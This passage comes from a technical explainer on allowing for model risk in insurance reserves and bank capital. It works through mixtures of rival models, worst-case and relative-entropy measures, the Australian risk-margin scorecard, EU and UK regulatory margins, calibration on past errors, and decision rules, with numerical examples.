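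It is harder to decide whether the group should see the results before setting the weights. People who know that a weight of 40% leads to a large reserve and 20% to a small one may settle on 20% without noticing why. But experts who never see the results may not understand what their weights imply. Bommer and Scherbaum note that earthquake experts can't easily tell how a choice deep in the logic tree will affect the final hazard. The group can deal with both problems by setting the weights, looking at the results, and then allowing changes, provided it keeps both sets of weights and justifies each change by something other than the size of the result.

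## Combining the models and reading a margin from the result

After weighting the models, the forecaster still has to combine their distributions into one. Some common methods discard most of the disagreement between the models, and therefore most of the margin.

Suppose a larger insurer has two models of the claims it has yet to pay, also called A and B. Both produce normal distributions, A with a mean of $100 million and a standard deviation of $10 million, and B with a mean of $140 million and a standard deviation of $15 million. The actuary finds them equally credible, takes $120 million as the central estimate, and wants a reserve with a 0.5% chance of falling short. That reserve is $126 million under A alone and $179 million under B alone. The figures below for this example are in millions of dollars.

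### Shifting one distribution

If this actuary takes the spread from model B alone, as the actuary in *Incorporating Model Error into the Actuary's Estimate of Uncertainty* does, the central estimate of 120 is at the 9th percentile of model B's distribution and model A's estimate of 100 is below the 1st.

Actuaries often correct for this by scaling, which means moving model B's distribution until its mean is 120. They can subtract 20 from every simulated outcome, which leaves the standard deviation at 15, or multiply every outcome by 120/140, which reduces it to 12.9. Model A's estimate moves up to the 9th percentile with subtraction and the 6th with multiplication, so it still looks like an outlier. In the paper's case study, model A's estimate for one year of claims was at the 3rd percentile after scaling.

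Scaling also makes the reserve too small. The 99.5th percentile of the shifted distribution is 159 with subtraction and 153 with multiplication. If model B is right, claims exceed 159 about 11% of the time and 153 about 19% of the time. Since the actuary gives model B an even chance of being right, claims would exceed these reserves about 5% and 10% of the time overall, instead of the intended 0.5%.

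Scaling is useful when the actuary knows that model A is too low and model B too high, and averages them only because the errors cancel. In that case, a method that treats both models as possibly right would count known errors as uncertainty. Bailey and Mackay (2015), in *Incorporating Model Error into the Actuary's Estimate*, a seminar talk on the same methods, distinguish knowing that a model is wrong from not knowing which model is right.

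### Sampling from both models

The paper's alternative is weighted sampling. The actuary simulates, say, 10,000 outcomes from each model, then assigns each of 10,000 draws to A or B in proportion to the weights and takes an outcome from the assigned model. Each model's simulations already contain process and parameter risk, so the resulting mixture covers those as well as the choice between the models. The mixture's 99.5th percentile is 175.

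This mixture has two peaks, one near 100 and one near 140. The central estimate of 120 is almost at the bottom of the dip between them, and an outcome near 120 is only 40% as likely as one near 100. The dip follows from the actuary's view that one of the two models is right, since neither model peaks at 120.

The paper suggests two ways to smooth the mixture if its shape bothers people. The actuary can replace it with a single-humped distribution, such as a gamma, that has the same mean and standard deviation. The paper warns that this changes the probabilities, and here it raises the 99.5th percentile from 175 to about 190, more than either model gives on its own. The actuary can instead spread the probability evenly across the middle of the range, which leaves the tail, and therefore the reserve, unchanged.

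*Assessing Financial Model Risk* (Barrieu and Scandolo, 2013) explicitly distinguishes a mixture of models from an average of their outcomes, which is easy to confuse with it. If the actuary paired each simulated outcome from model A with one from model B and averaged each pair, the models' random errors would partly cancel, reducing the standard deviation to 9 and the reserve to 143. Averaging the two models' 99.5th percentiles instead gives a reserve of 152, which is too low 21% of the time if model B is right. The Texas windstorm formula also averages percentiles, so it doesn't produce the mixture's 1-in-50-year loss. The difference is probably small, because the Texas models are much closer together, relative to their spread, than A and B.

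Estimating high percentiles also takes many simulations. Out of 1,000 draws, only about five exceed the 99.5th percentile, so the estimated reserve can easily be off by 2 or 3. With 10,000 draws, the typical error is below 1.

### How much the weight matters

The variance of a mixture has two parts:

Var = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²

where wᵢ, μᵢ and σᵢ are each model's weight, mean and standard deviation, and μ̄ is the weighted average of the means. The first part is the average variance within the models. With equal weights it is (100 + 225)/2, or 162.5. The second part comes from the disagreement between them and is 20², or 400. The total is 562.5, which makes the standard deviation 23.7, larger than either model's own.

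Disagreement therefore accounts for 71% of the variance. More data could reduce the parameter risk within each model, but the 400 from disagreement would shrink only if the two means moved closer together. When Bailey and Mackay move two distributions apart without changing either one's coefficient of variation, the mixture's coefficient of variation rises from 9% to 23%. In the case study, the coefficients of variation for the three most recent years were between 11% and 17% when model B was scaled, and between 20% and 25% with weighted sampling.

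Changing the weight on model B has a very uneven effect:

| Weight on B | Central estimate | 95th percentile | 99.5th percentile | Margin at the 99.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 116 | 126 | 26 |
| 1% | 100 | 117 | 140 | 40 |
| 5% | 102 | 124 | 159 | 57 |
| 10% | 104 | 140 | 165 | 61 |
| 50% | 120 | 159 | 175 | 55 |
| 100% | 140 | 165 | 179 | 39 |

The reserve at the 99.5th percentile depends more on whether model B is included than on its exact weight. Giving model B a weight of 5% adds 33 to the reserve, raising the weight from 5% to 50% adds another 16, and raising it from 50% to 100% adds 4.

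This happens because nearly all claims above 140 come from model B, so the mixture's failure rate is model B's weight multiplied by model B's failure rate. With a 5% weight, model B may fail 10% of the time, so the reserve is its 90th percentile. With a 50% weight, it may fail 1% of the time, so the reserve is its 99th percentile, which is only 16 higher.

The pattern holds only when the weights are large compared with the permitted failure rate. At the 95th percentile, the first 5% of weight adds only 8 to the reserve, and the next 45 percentage points add 35. So an insurer that accepts a failure one year in 20 has good reason to argue about the weights, while an insurer that accepts one in 200 should spend more of its time choosing which models to include.

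The margin over the central estimate is largest when model B has a weight of roughly 10% to 20%, because the central estimate is still close to model A's but the reserve is already close to model B's. The standard deviation is a poor guide to this margin. When model B has a weight of 5%, the standard deviation is 13.5, and a normal distribution with that standard deviation and the same mean would give a reserve of 137 instead of 159.

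### Adding several lines

An insurer usually needs a reserve for a total, such as the sum of several lines of business or several years of claims. The actuary must decide whether a model that is wrong for one line is likely to be wrong for the others. An actuary who samples each line separately assumes that it isn't, and also loses any correlation between lines within a model, which often arises because the same parameter estimates are used for all of them.

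Rank tying restores the correlation between lines within a model. The actuary keeps the mixed outcomes for each line but reorders them to match the ranks in one model's simulations. If model B's third simulation contains its largest outcome for line 1 and its fourth-largest for line 2, the third total is the sum of the largest mixed outcome for line 1 and the fourth-largest for line 2. The method uses one model's pattern of parameter risk and assumes that model error adds no further link between lines.

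Model tying assumes that model error is shared. The actuary rearranges the list of draws so that each simulation uses the same model for as many lines as possible.

Suppose every line has the same two models, A and B, with equal weights, and that outcomes within each model are independent from line to line. The margin per line at the 99.5th percentile of the total is:

| Number of lines | Rank tying | Model tying |
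|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 35 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 31 |
| 100 | 6 | 23 |

With rank tying, model risk averages out as lines are added, as if it were chance variation, but with model tying the margin per line can't fall below 20. This is because every line costs 20 more than the central estimate if model B is right.

The choice should depend on why the models differ. In the paper's example, two methods differ only in their allowance for claims that settle late. That allowance enters every year's estimate, so an error in it affects them all. If the models instead disagree because each year has few claims and the figures fluctuate, their errors may be unrelated from year to year.

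Model tying doesn't always increase the spread of the total. If model A forecasts 100 for one line and 140 for another, and model B forecasts the reverse, the total is 240 under both models and the errors cancel.

Bailey and Mackay note that when the weights are the same for every line, picking the model once per simulation and using it for all lines is simpler and gives a very similar result. This doesn't work if the weights vary. An actuary might trust model A for older years and model B for recent ones, and then some simulations have to combine the two. Bailey and Mackay consider that desirable as long as the actuary had a reason for changing the weights. With three or more models, several rearrangements may link the models equally well but produce different distributions for the total.

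### Margins that need no weights

Banks face a similar problem when valuing complex contracts that nobody trades. In 1997, the New York derivatives unit of Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi lost $83 million because its model overvalued a portfolio of interest-rate contracts. In *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments*, Cont (2006) describes this loss and argues against averaging the models in such cases. Bankers have little experience of assigning probabilities to rival pricing models. Averaging also mainly improves predictions, whereas a risk manager wants to know how far off a valuation could be.

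Cont's measure is the range, the highest value under any candidate model minus the lowest. For models A and B, it is 40 for the means and 53 for the 99.5th percentiles. Adding mixtures of the two models doesn't change the range, so we don't need weights.

The range means more in Cont's setting than in most, because every candidate must reproduce the known prices of contracts that do trade. An option to buy a share for $100, for example, is worth more when the share price is more volatile. Suppose the share trades at $100, interest rates are zero, and the price of a one-year option implies an average volatility of 20%. Volatility might be a constant 20% in one model, and 25% for six months and then 13% in another. Both models match the price of the one-year option, but they value a six-month option at $5.64 and $7.04, a range of $1.40. Each additional market price the models must match can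 only narrow the range. Insurers seldom have market prices to match, so their range depends almost entirely on which candidates they choose.

In *Model Risk and Regulatory Capital*, Kerkhof, Melenberg and Schumacher (2002) start from the model a bank uses and calculate the required capital under every model in a "tolerance set" around it. The bank holds the difference between the highest requirement and the one from its own model as a reserve for model risk. In their examples with shares and options, using the wrong kind of model mattered much more than estimating its parameters badly. They developed the procedure further in *Model risk and capital reserves* (2010).

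Barrieu and Scandolo turn this reserve into two pure numbers. Let R be the requirement under the model in use, and let H and L be the highest and lowest requirements under any candidate. Then

absolute measure = H/R − 1

relative measure = (H − R) / (H − L)

The absolute measure is the percentage increase needed to cover the worst candidate. The relative measure is 0 if the insurer already holds the worst-case amount and 1 if it uses the most optimistic candidate.

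| Distribution in use | Requirement | Addition to reach the worst case | Absolute measure | Relative measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 126 | 53 | 42% | 1 |
| 5% weight on B | 159 | 19 | 12% | 0.37 |
| 50% weight on B | 175 | 4 | 2% | 0.07 |
| B alone | 179 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The absolute measure depends on where the insurer starts counting. If it has already set aside 100 and counts only what it needs beyond that, the requirements are 26 and 79, and the absolute measure for model A rises from 42% to 205%, while the relative measure stays the same.

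The absolute measure also depends heavily on the set of candidates. If the insurer admits every distribution with model A's mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality gives a worst-case requirement of 241, which is 14.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the absolute measure for model A is 92%. Yet this set excludes model B, because its mean is different.

### One extreme candidate

These measures ignore how plausible the worst model is, so a single extreme candidate can determine them. Suppose someone adds a model C with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 30, which has a 99.5th percentile of 277. The range of requirements and the addition that model A needs both grow from 53 to 152. The absolute measure for model A rises from 42% to 120%, and the relative measure for the equal mixture of A and B rises from 0.07 to 0.68.

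A mixture can take account of doubts about model C by giving it a small weight, whereas the worst case is 277 whatever the weight. If C has a weight of 0.1% and A and B share the rest equally, the requirement is 176, only 1 higher than before. If C has a weight of 1%, which is twice the permitted failure rate, the requirement rises to 200.

An absurdly optimistic model also distorts some of the measures. Adding a model with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 more than doubles the range, to 116, although nobody needs a larger reserve because of it. It also cuts the relative measure for model A from 1 to 0.46, which makes model A look safer. As Barrieu and Scandolo point out, adding models can never lower the absolute measure, but it can raise or lower the relative measure.

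Bignozzi and Tsanakas found that model uncertainty still had a substantial effect on capital set by worst-case procedures, while Bayesian methods with several candidate models partly removed that effect. This favours a mixture when the forecaster can defend even rough weights. The weight-free figures are still worth reporting alongside the mixture, because they show how much of the possible disagreement the weights have covered. In the example, the equal mixture is within 4 of the worst case, so the choice between them would hardly affect the reserve.

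### Every distribution within a given distance

A worst case over a short list covers only the models someone has thought of. Another approach starts from one reference model and admits every distribution within a chosen distance of it, including ones nobody has named. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, define model risk as the largest expected loss over such a set. Their main example of a distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (relative entropy), and they call the largest permitted distance the radius, k.

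For a normal reference model, the worst expected loss is

μ + σ√(2k)

With model A as the reference and a radius of 0.5, this is 100 + 10 × 1, or 110.

The same idea works for a failure rate. If a reserve fails with probability p under the reference model, the highest failure rate q within the set satisfies

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = k

The worst distribution makes every outcome above the reserve more likely by the same factor and every outcome below it slightly less likely. For model A's reserve of 126 and a radius of 0.1, the factor is about 12, and the failure rate rises from 0.5% to 6.2%.

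Glasserman and Xu (2014) calculate such worst cases by reweighting simulated outcomes from the reference model, so they don't have to build or run another model. A loan portfolio example in the thesis behind this work, Xu's *Financial Portfolio Risk Management* (2013), shows why they don't simply vary the parameters. The worst case within a given distance was well beyond what the reference model could produce with its parameters changed to match.

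The difficulty is choosing the radius, which Breuer and Csiszár write "has to be chosen by hand". The choice matters a great deal:

| Radius around model A | Highest failure rate of a reserve of 126 | Reserve that never fails more than 0.5% of the time within the set | Observations needed to detect such a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 126 | – |
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 135 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 4.1% | 152 | 60 |
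| 0.1 | 6.2% | 168 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 243 | 6 |

The last column uses Xu's interpretation of relative entropy as the extra information needed to prefer another distribution to the reference. If the true distribution is at distance k from the reference, the odds in its favour after n observations are typically exp(n × k), as in Bayesian model averaging. The column gives the number of observations at which these odds reach 20 to 1. Ten observations can therefore detect distances above about 0.3, where the reserve is 212. Any reserve from 126 to 212 remains compatible with the data, but this range depends on the choice of 20 to 1 as the threshold.

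Even the largest set in the table does not contain model B, which is at a distance of 8.2 from model A. It does contain a mixture with 5% on model B, because that mixture is at most 0.05 × 8.2, or 0.41, from model A. The distance also depends on which model it is measured from. Model A is at a distance of 3.7 when measured from model B, so the same radius can mean different things for two insurers that use different reference models.

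Distances other than relative entropy are also possible. Breuer and Csiszár report that no set of principles singles it out for measuring risk. Relative entropy can fail when losses have heavy tails, and Xu switches to a related measure in those cases. *Non-Parametric Robust Model Risk Measurement with Path-Dependent Loss Functions* (2019) extends Glasserman and Xu's method to a family of distances and to models that follow prices through time.

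A set based on relative entropy also excludes any outcome that has zero probability under the reference model. If the reference model caps claims at 200, so does every distribution in the set, however large the radius. Breuer and Csiszár acknowledge the general objection but don't consider it serious in practice, since the set can be extended to distributions that give nearly the same expected losses. That defence doesn't help an insurer whose model leaves out a whole type of loss.

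In *A Novel Approach to Quantification of Model Risk for Practitioners*, Krajčovičová, Pérez Velasco and Vázquez (2017) propose setting the radius according to how the bank uses the model and allowing more uncertainty in the tails than in the middle. They concede that measuring model risk requires another model, which can also be wrong.

### Leaning towards the pessimistic model

One recent proposal falls between equal weights and the worst case. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *Diversified-Risk-Perception Risk Measures and Portfolio Selection*, start with equal weights on M models and let them shift towards the pessimistic ones, by an amount that grows with the disagreement between the models. The weights qᵢ must satisfy

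Σ qᵢ ln(M × qᵢ) ≤ δ₀ + δ₁D

The left side is the relative entropy between the new weights and equal weights. D measures disagreement, and δ₀ and δ₁ are constants. The weights chosen are those that give the highest expected shortfall within this limit, where expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes.

Each model's simulated losses are first sorted from smallest to largest. D is then the average gap between losses of the same rank, taken over all pairs of models, divided by the standard deviation of all the simulated losses together. For models A and B, the average gap is 40 and the standard deviation is 23.7, so D is 1.69.

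If δ₀ is zero and δ₁ is 0.1, the weight on model B rises from 50% to 78%. If model B's mean were 110 instead of 140, D would be 0.74 and the weight would be 69%. With the original mean of 140, the extra weight raises the reserve only from 175 to 177, because equal weights had already covered most of the difference between the models. The method would matter more at the 95th percentile, or with a longer list of models, where equal weighting gives the most pessimistic model a small share.

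Liu and colleagues prove that the weights approach equality as D and δ₀ approach zero, and that under certain conditions the most pessimistic model gets all the weight as D grows without limit. But D, their measure of disagreement, never exceeds 2, however far apart the models are, because they divide the gaps by the overall spread. Whether the method ever reaches the worst case therefore depends on the constants. With models A and B and δ₀ at zero, δ₁ would have to be at least 0.41 for it to do so.

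They chose the constants that gave the highest Sharpe ratio (the return above a risk-free rate, divided by volatility) on three months of share prices. They tested the method on shares in the United States, China and South Korea over two periods, with five candidate models of losses. Each test compared the combination with the five single models and the market index, and the combination's Sharpe ratio always ranked in the top three of the seven. The single models were less consistent. In China, a model that simply reuses past losses came first in the earlier period and fifth in the later one.

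These results support using several models instead of one. They don't show that giving more weight to pessimistic models works better than equal weights, because each rival strategy relied on a single model. The results also measure investment performance, not how often losses exceeded the forecast. An insurer that wants a 0.5% failure rate has no Sharpe ratio to maximise and would have to choose δ₀ and δ₁ by judgement.

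## Setting a margin by scorecard, rule or past errors, and testing it

The methods for combining models still require someone to choose a radius or a constant by hand. Many actuaries and regulators set the allowance for model risk more directly, by grading the model, following a rule, or looking up how wrong similar estimates have been.

### The Australian scorecard

Marshall, Collings, Hodson and O'Dowd published the best-known scorecard in *A Framework for Assessing Risk Margins* (2008), written for Australian general insurers. Australian rules require these insurers to hold enough to cover unpaid claims with a probability of at least 75%.

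The framework divides the uncertainty into three parts. Independent risk is process risk plus the random part of parameter risk. External systemic risk comes from future changes that affect many claims together, such as a court ruling that raises every payout. Internal systemic risk is the chance that the actuary's valuation model represents the claims badly, which is close to model risk.

Statistics can measure independent risk but not internal systemic risk, so the actuary scores the model against good practice. The indicators include how many independent models the actuary ran, how far their results differ, whether the chosen predictors of claim costs are stable, and whether the data match the accounts. The actuary averages the scores and converts the average into a coefficient of variation.

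In this example, an insurer has a central estimate of $100 million for unpaid claims. The scores, weights and conversion scale are invented. The scale converts an average score below 2 into a coefficient of variation of 14%, a score between 2 and 3 into 10%, between 3 and 4 into 7%, and above 4 into 5%.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Score the model's structure | 2 out of 5 | Judgement |
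| Score the choice of parameters | 3 out of 5 | Judgement |
| Score the data | 4 out of 5 | Judgement, with some documents to check |
| Weight the scores 50%, 25% and 25% | 2.75 | Judgement |
| Convert the average score | 10% | Judgement |
| Estimate independent risk | 6% | Statistics |
| Estimate external systemic risk | 8% | Mostly judgement |
| Combine the three: √(10² + 6² + 8²) | 14.1% | Arithmetic, after a judgement that they are unrelated |
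| Choose a normal distribution and take its 75th percentile | Margin of $9.5 million | Judgement, then arithmetic |

Raising the first score from 2 to 3 moves the model into the next band and cuts the margin to $8.2 million. At the 99.5th percentile, the same one-point increase cuts the margin by about $5 million. An insurer with several lines of business also has to judge how correlated the model errors are across lines, for example because one actuary valued every line from the same template.

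The conversion from score to percentage is the weakest step. Marshall and colleagues argue sensibly that the scale should not fall to zero, since even an excellent model is a simplification, and that improving a poor model helps more than improving a fair one. These arguments settle the scale's shape but not its level. They suggest comparing old estimates with what the claims eventually cost, and rerunning the current method on older data. But the errors found this way contain all three kinds of risk. In the example, the two scores imply total coefficients of variation of 14.1% and 12.2%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting this difference would need roughly 140 unrelated valuations.

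A scorecard also measures how carefully a model was built and documented, which is not quite the same as how accurate it is. The bicycle insurer could document model A perfectly, reconcile every theft and earn the highest score, and model B would still forecast 30% more thefts.

The method has lasted anyway. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2026) includes the paper in the reading for its autumn 2026 exam on estimating claims. The Actuaries Institute borrowed ideas from the paper for life insurance in a 2016 technical paper. When it later asked Australian life insurers whether revisiting the industry's approach to risk margins should be a priority, 68% answered that the approach was working well. That is good evidence that actuaries can use the framework. But a margin can be too small for years before anyone notices, so the insurers would probably have given the same answer if every margin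 were a third too small.

### The EU's 90% target

Regulators often set a confidence level and tell firms to find the margin that meets it. For example, banks use models to value contracts that rarely trade, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2020) requires them to deduct an "additional valuation adjustment" from their capital in case those values are too generous.

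The model risk rule in Better Regulation's *Article 11 Calculation of model risk AVA* requires a bank to produce a range of plausible valuations from alternative models. The bank then picks the point in that range where it is 90% confident of selling at that price or better.

A range of valuations has no 90% point until someone assigns probabilities to it. Suppose a bank carries a contract at €10 million, and four reasonable models value it at €9.2, €9.6, €10.0 and €10.4 million. If every price in the range is equally likely, the 90% point is €9.32 million and the adjustment is €680,000. If each model has a probability of a quarter, the 90% point is the lowest valuation and the adjustment is €800,000. A normal distribution fitted to the four values gives an adjustment of €860,000, which puts the price slightly below the whole range. The bank could defend any of these adjustments, and a single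 sale would not show which was right.

A bank that cannot produce a range uses an "expert-based approach" instead. The UK kept the article when it left the EU, and the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2016) lists five things the experts must consider, including how complex the products are and whether the market for them is one-way. It gives no numbers for any of the five, but the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the standard, set the same 90% target for this approach.

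In its consultation, the EBA (2013) accepted that for most uncertain positions it is "not possible to statistically achieve a specified level of certainty". It kept the 90% target because it thought a stated level would make banks interpret "prudent" more consistently. That is a fair reason to put a number in a rule, provided nobody reads the 90% as a measured success rate.

The regulation also lets banks add up their individual model adjustments and deduct only half the total, because the valuations are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. In June 2020, during the pandemic, the Commission temporarily reduced the share deducted from 50% to 34%, although the banks' models had not become more reliable.

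### Separate margins for known faults

European guidance on credit risk makes a more useful distinction. Banks that use their own models to set capital must estimate each borrower's probability of default and add a "margin of conservatism". The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) divide this margin into three categories. Category A covers faults in data and method. Category B covers changes in the bank's lending or in the outside world that make past data less relevant. Category C covers "general estimation error", which is close to parameter risk in the narrow sense.

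Category C is the one that can be handled statistically. If 40 of 2,000 similar loans defaulted in a year, the estimated probability of default is 2%, with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points if the defaults are independent. A bank adds 0.40 points for 90% confidence, or 0.73 for 99%. *The Estimation Risk and the IRB Supervisory Formula*, an EBA staff paper, derives a correction that makes defaults exceed the bank's estimated percentile exactly as often as intended, as the t-distribution margin does for insurers.

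Nothing comparable exists for categories A and B. Suppose the bank discovers that a lender it took over failed to record some defaults. It raises its estimate from 2% to 2.2% and must then add a margin for the uncertainty in that correction. The right margin could be 0.1 or 0.5 percentage points, depending on how many defaults went unrecorded, which the bank doesn't know. The result still goes into a capital formula with a nominal confidence level of 99.9% over a year, so a very precise claim rests partly on a margin set by judgement.

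Both categories also start from a deficiency the bank has identified, so a model with the wrong form but no visible signs of it gets no margin.

In a discussion paper on simplifying the rules, the EBA (2026) reports that banks calculate category C so differently that their results are hard to compare, and it considers standardising the calculation. For categories A and B, it is considering an optional fallback for cases where a detailed calculation would be complex or might count the same fault twice. A simple add-on would save banks a lot of work of doubtful value, but it would not make the margin any easier to verify.

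### The UK's capital add-on

Since the end of 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has been able to approve an insurer's capital model despite a known weakness and require extra capital, called an add-on, to cover it. The PRA's policy statement *Solvency II* (2024) defines the add-on as the difference between the capital requirement from the insurer's model and the requirement after the PRA modifies that model to reflect the insurer's actual risks. If the original model requires £200 million and the modified version £212 million, the add-on is £12 million.

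This works well for a specific omission, such as a risk that the insurer can estimate separately. But if the insurer has used the wrong kind of distribution, the PRA needs to know the right one to calculate the difference. Where changes to the model aren't enough, the PRA may use another method or, as a last resort, compare the insurer with similar firms, though their models may share the fault.

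The PRA Rulebook's *General Provisions for the Calculation of the SCR* sets a target of 99.5% confidence over one year, the same as the EU's Solvency II. The PRA expects add-ons for residual weaknesses to total less than 10% of an insurer's capital requirement, and treats a gap of 15% or more as a significant fault in the model.

These thresholds are small compared with the effect of choosing a distribution. Even with a known mean and standard deviation, replacing a normal distribution with a logistic raises the 99.5% margin by 13%, and replacing it with a Gumbel raises it by 43%. Frankland and colleagues found that tests on 20 observations seldom distinguish these shapes. So the error in an insurer's model could be well above the PRA's threshold for a significant fault, and neither the insurer nor the PRA would have the data to detect it.

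One advantage of the add-on over a permanent margin is that it gives the insurer a reason to improve the model. Under the PRA Rulebook's *Solvency Capital Requirement*, the insurer must make all reasonable efforts to fix the weakness. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well this works, because the PRA leaves these add-ons out of its regular public report. Hymans Robertson's *Newsflash PRA Policy Statement 2 24 on Solvency UK Reform* (2024) notes that the PRA also dropped a proposal to make insurers disclose them.

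### Calibrating on past surprises

Another approach is to check how often past error bars were too narrow and widen new ones accordingly. This can capture mistakes that nobody thought to list, because the past record includes such mistakes.

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, much better ones, and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,796 km/s, give or take 4. In 1941 he revised it to 299,776, again give or take 4. The value fixed since 1983 is 299,792.458, so the first estimate was within its stated uncertainty, but the revision was off by about four times its own. If 4 km/s was a standard deviation, an error that large should occur about once in 26,000 cases.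 Physicists then often quoted a "probable error" instead, which the true error exceeds half the time. If 4 km/s was a probable error, an error that large should occur about once in 180 cases.

Alexander Shlyakhter turned such records into a formula in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994). He assumed that the true standard deviation is the stated one multiplied by an unknown factor t, which is at least 1. The amount by which t exceeds 1 follows the upper half of a normal distribution with spread u. If u is zero, the error bars are right. For errors of more than about three stated standard deviations, the chance of an error larger than x of them is roughly

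exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

when u is 1 or more. Shlyakhter found that u was about 1 for measurements in physics and about 3 for projections of population and energy use. Working through the full distribution gives these figures:

| u | Share of true values outside a stated 95% interval | Standard deviations each side for a real 95% interval | Standard deviations for a one-sided 99.5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
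| 0 | 5% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 (physics) | 26% | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 3 (population and energy) | 48% | 8.1 | 12.8 |

In the last row, a forecaster needs a margin about five times the textbook one. This larger margin is almost as large as the 14.1 standard deviations given by Cantelli's inequality.

It isn't clear that an insurer should use a multiplier of five. Energy forecasters tended to publish high and low cases without saying how likely they were, so Shlyakhter had to treat those cases as the ends of an interval. Many of the forecasts were also for the same year, so one unexpected change in oil prices could make dozens of them wrong.

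The insurer's own past errors are a better guide, if it has enough of them. Suppose its last ten forecasts had a root-mean-square error of twice the stated standard deviation. Doubling the margin is a reasonable start, but if the errors are independent and normal, the 95% interval for the right multiple runs from 1.4 to 3.5. The insurer should check whether it has already widened its error bars in response to those misses, so that it doesn't correct for them twice.

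There is an exact version that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the next error is as likely as any past one to be the largest, then with n past errors the chance that it exceeds them all is

1 / (n + 1)

A margin equal to the largest past shortfall therefore fails 5% of the time with 19 past errors, and 0.5% of the time with 199. This calibration is objective, and it covers model risk too. But the errors must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new forecasting method or a change in the world breaks that condition, and that is when people worry most about model risk. I would trust a past-error margin for next year's bicycle thefts more than for thefts in the first year after cordless grinders go on sale.

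### Testing a margin on invented data

A forecaster can test a margin before relying on it by simulating data for which the right answer is known. Stuart Jarvis, James Sharpe and Andrew Smith describe how in *Ersatz Model Tests* (2017). The forecaster picks a reference model and uses it to simulate a past and a future. The forecaster then fits a second model, the ersatz model, to the simulated past alone, uses that second model to set the margin, and checks whether the simulated future stays within it. Repeating this thousands of times gives a failure rate.

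Suppose the bicycle insurer's 2,000 policy-years are five years of 400 policies. In model A the theft rate is always 5%. In model B it climbs from 4% to 6% over the five years and reaches 6.5% in the next. The insurer wants a reserve that fails 1% of the time, which in its actual records means adding 25% to model A's forecast. It also adds 25% to model B's, having assumed that both forecasts are equally precise in proportion to their size. These are the approximate failure rates:

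| Reserve built on | Data generated by A | Data generated by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.6% | 67% |
| Model B | 20% | 14% |

Model A's reserve fails slightly too often even when model A is right, because a simulated past with few thefts leads the insurer to underestimate both the theft rate and its own uncertainty. The excess is too large to be simulation noise, since 10,000 runs would measure a 1% failure rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. The 67% is the model risk the insurer was worried about.

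Surprisingly, model B's reserve fails far too often (14% of the time) even on data from model B itself, because extending a line fitted to five yearly rates to a sixth year gives a much less certain forecast than taking an average. The forecast has a standard deviation of about 122 thefts, not the 69 that the insurer assumed. Correcting this raises the reserve under model B alone from $1.62 million to $1.87 million. With a 30% weight on model B, the reserve rises from about $1.56 million to $1.75 million.

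### Dropping models and varying weights

The insurer can then recalculate the corrected reserve without each model in turn, and across the range of weights that its staff would accept:

| Weight on model B | Reserve |
|---|---|
| 0% (model B dropped) | $1.25 million |
| 10% | $1.61 million |
| 30% | $1.75 million |
| 50% | $1.80 million |
| 100% (model A dropped) | $1.87 million |

Dropping model B lowers the reserve by $500,000, while dropping model A raises it by only $120,000. The reserve depends mostly on model B, so the insurer should focus on checking the evidence for a rising theft rate. A margin for a rising rate ought to depend on the model that contains one, so this result is a problem only if nobody can defend that model. A large change is also a problem if the dropped model was a near-copy of another, because it means the copies were getting too much weight.

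Varying the weight from 10% to 50% changes the reserve by 12%. Whether that is a failure depends on the decision. If the insurer has $2 million available, every weight in the range leads to the same action. If it has $1.7 million, its staff can't tell whether that is enough, and quoting a single weight would hide this uncertainty.

Before running the tests, the insurer should write down the highest failure rate it will accept. For instance, it might set a limit of 5% if the less favoured model turns out to be right. The $1.75 million reserve would pass, because it fails about 3.3% of the time under model B and almost never under model A. With a limit of 2%, the insurer would need a larger reserve. If the staff choose the limit after seeing the 3.3%, they can set it high enough for the reserve to pass.

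Generating data from a model that is not on the list is also worthwhile. Suppose the theft rate is a constant 5%, but each year there is a 2% chance that a gang empties a warehouse of 400 insured bicycles. In a year with such a raid, thefts average about 900 and cost $1.8 million, so the $1.75 million reserve usually falls short. Overall, it falls short in about 1.7% of years, although it covered both original models reasonably well. The insurer can raise the reserve, exclude warehouses from its policies, or accept the risk, but it can't determine from five years of records whether 2% is the right chance to plan for.

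## Choosing an action when no weights can be defended

An insurer that can't defend a weight for either of its models still has to decide how much money to hold in reserve. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, which give different reserves even in a very small example. To choose a rule, the insurer has to decide what it most wants to avoid, which may be easier than deciding which model is right.

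### One reserve under three rules

Suppose claims will be exactly 100 if model A is right and 140 if model B is right, with all figures in millions of dollars. Each million the insurer holds but doesn't need costs it 1, because the money could have earned more elsewhere. Each million it lacks costs 4, because it has to raise it in a hurry. The total cost is the claims plus whichever penalty applies. Regret is how much lower the total cost would have been had the insurer known which model was right.

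| Reserve | Total cost if A is right | Total cost if B is right | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 160 |
| 120 | 120 | 220 | 20 | 80 |
| 132 | 132 | 172 | 32 | 32 |
| 140 | 140 | 140 | 40 | 0 |

Minimising the worst total cost gives a reserve of 140. Minimising the largest regret gives 132, where the two regrets are equal.

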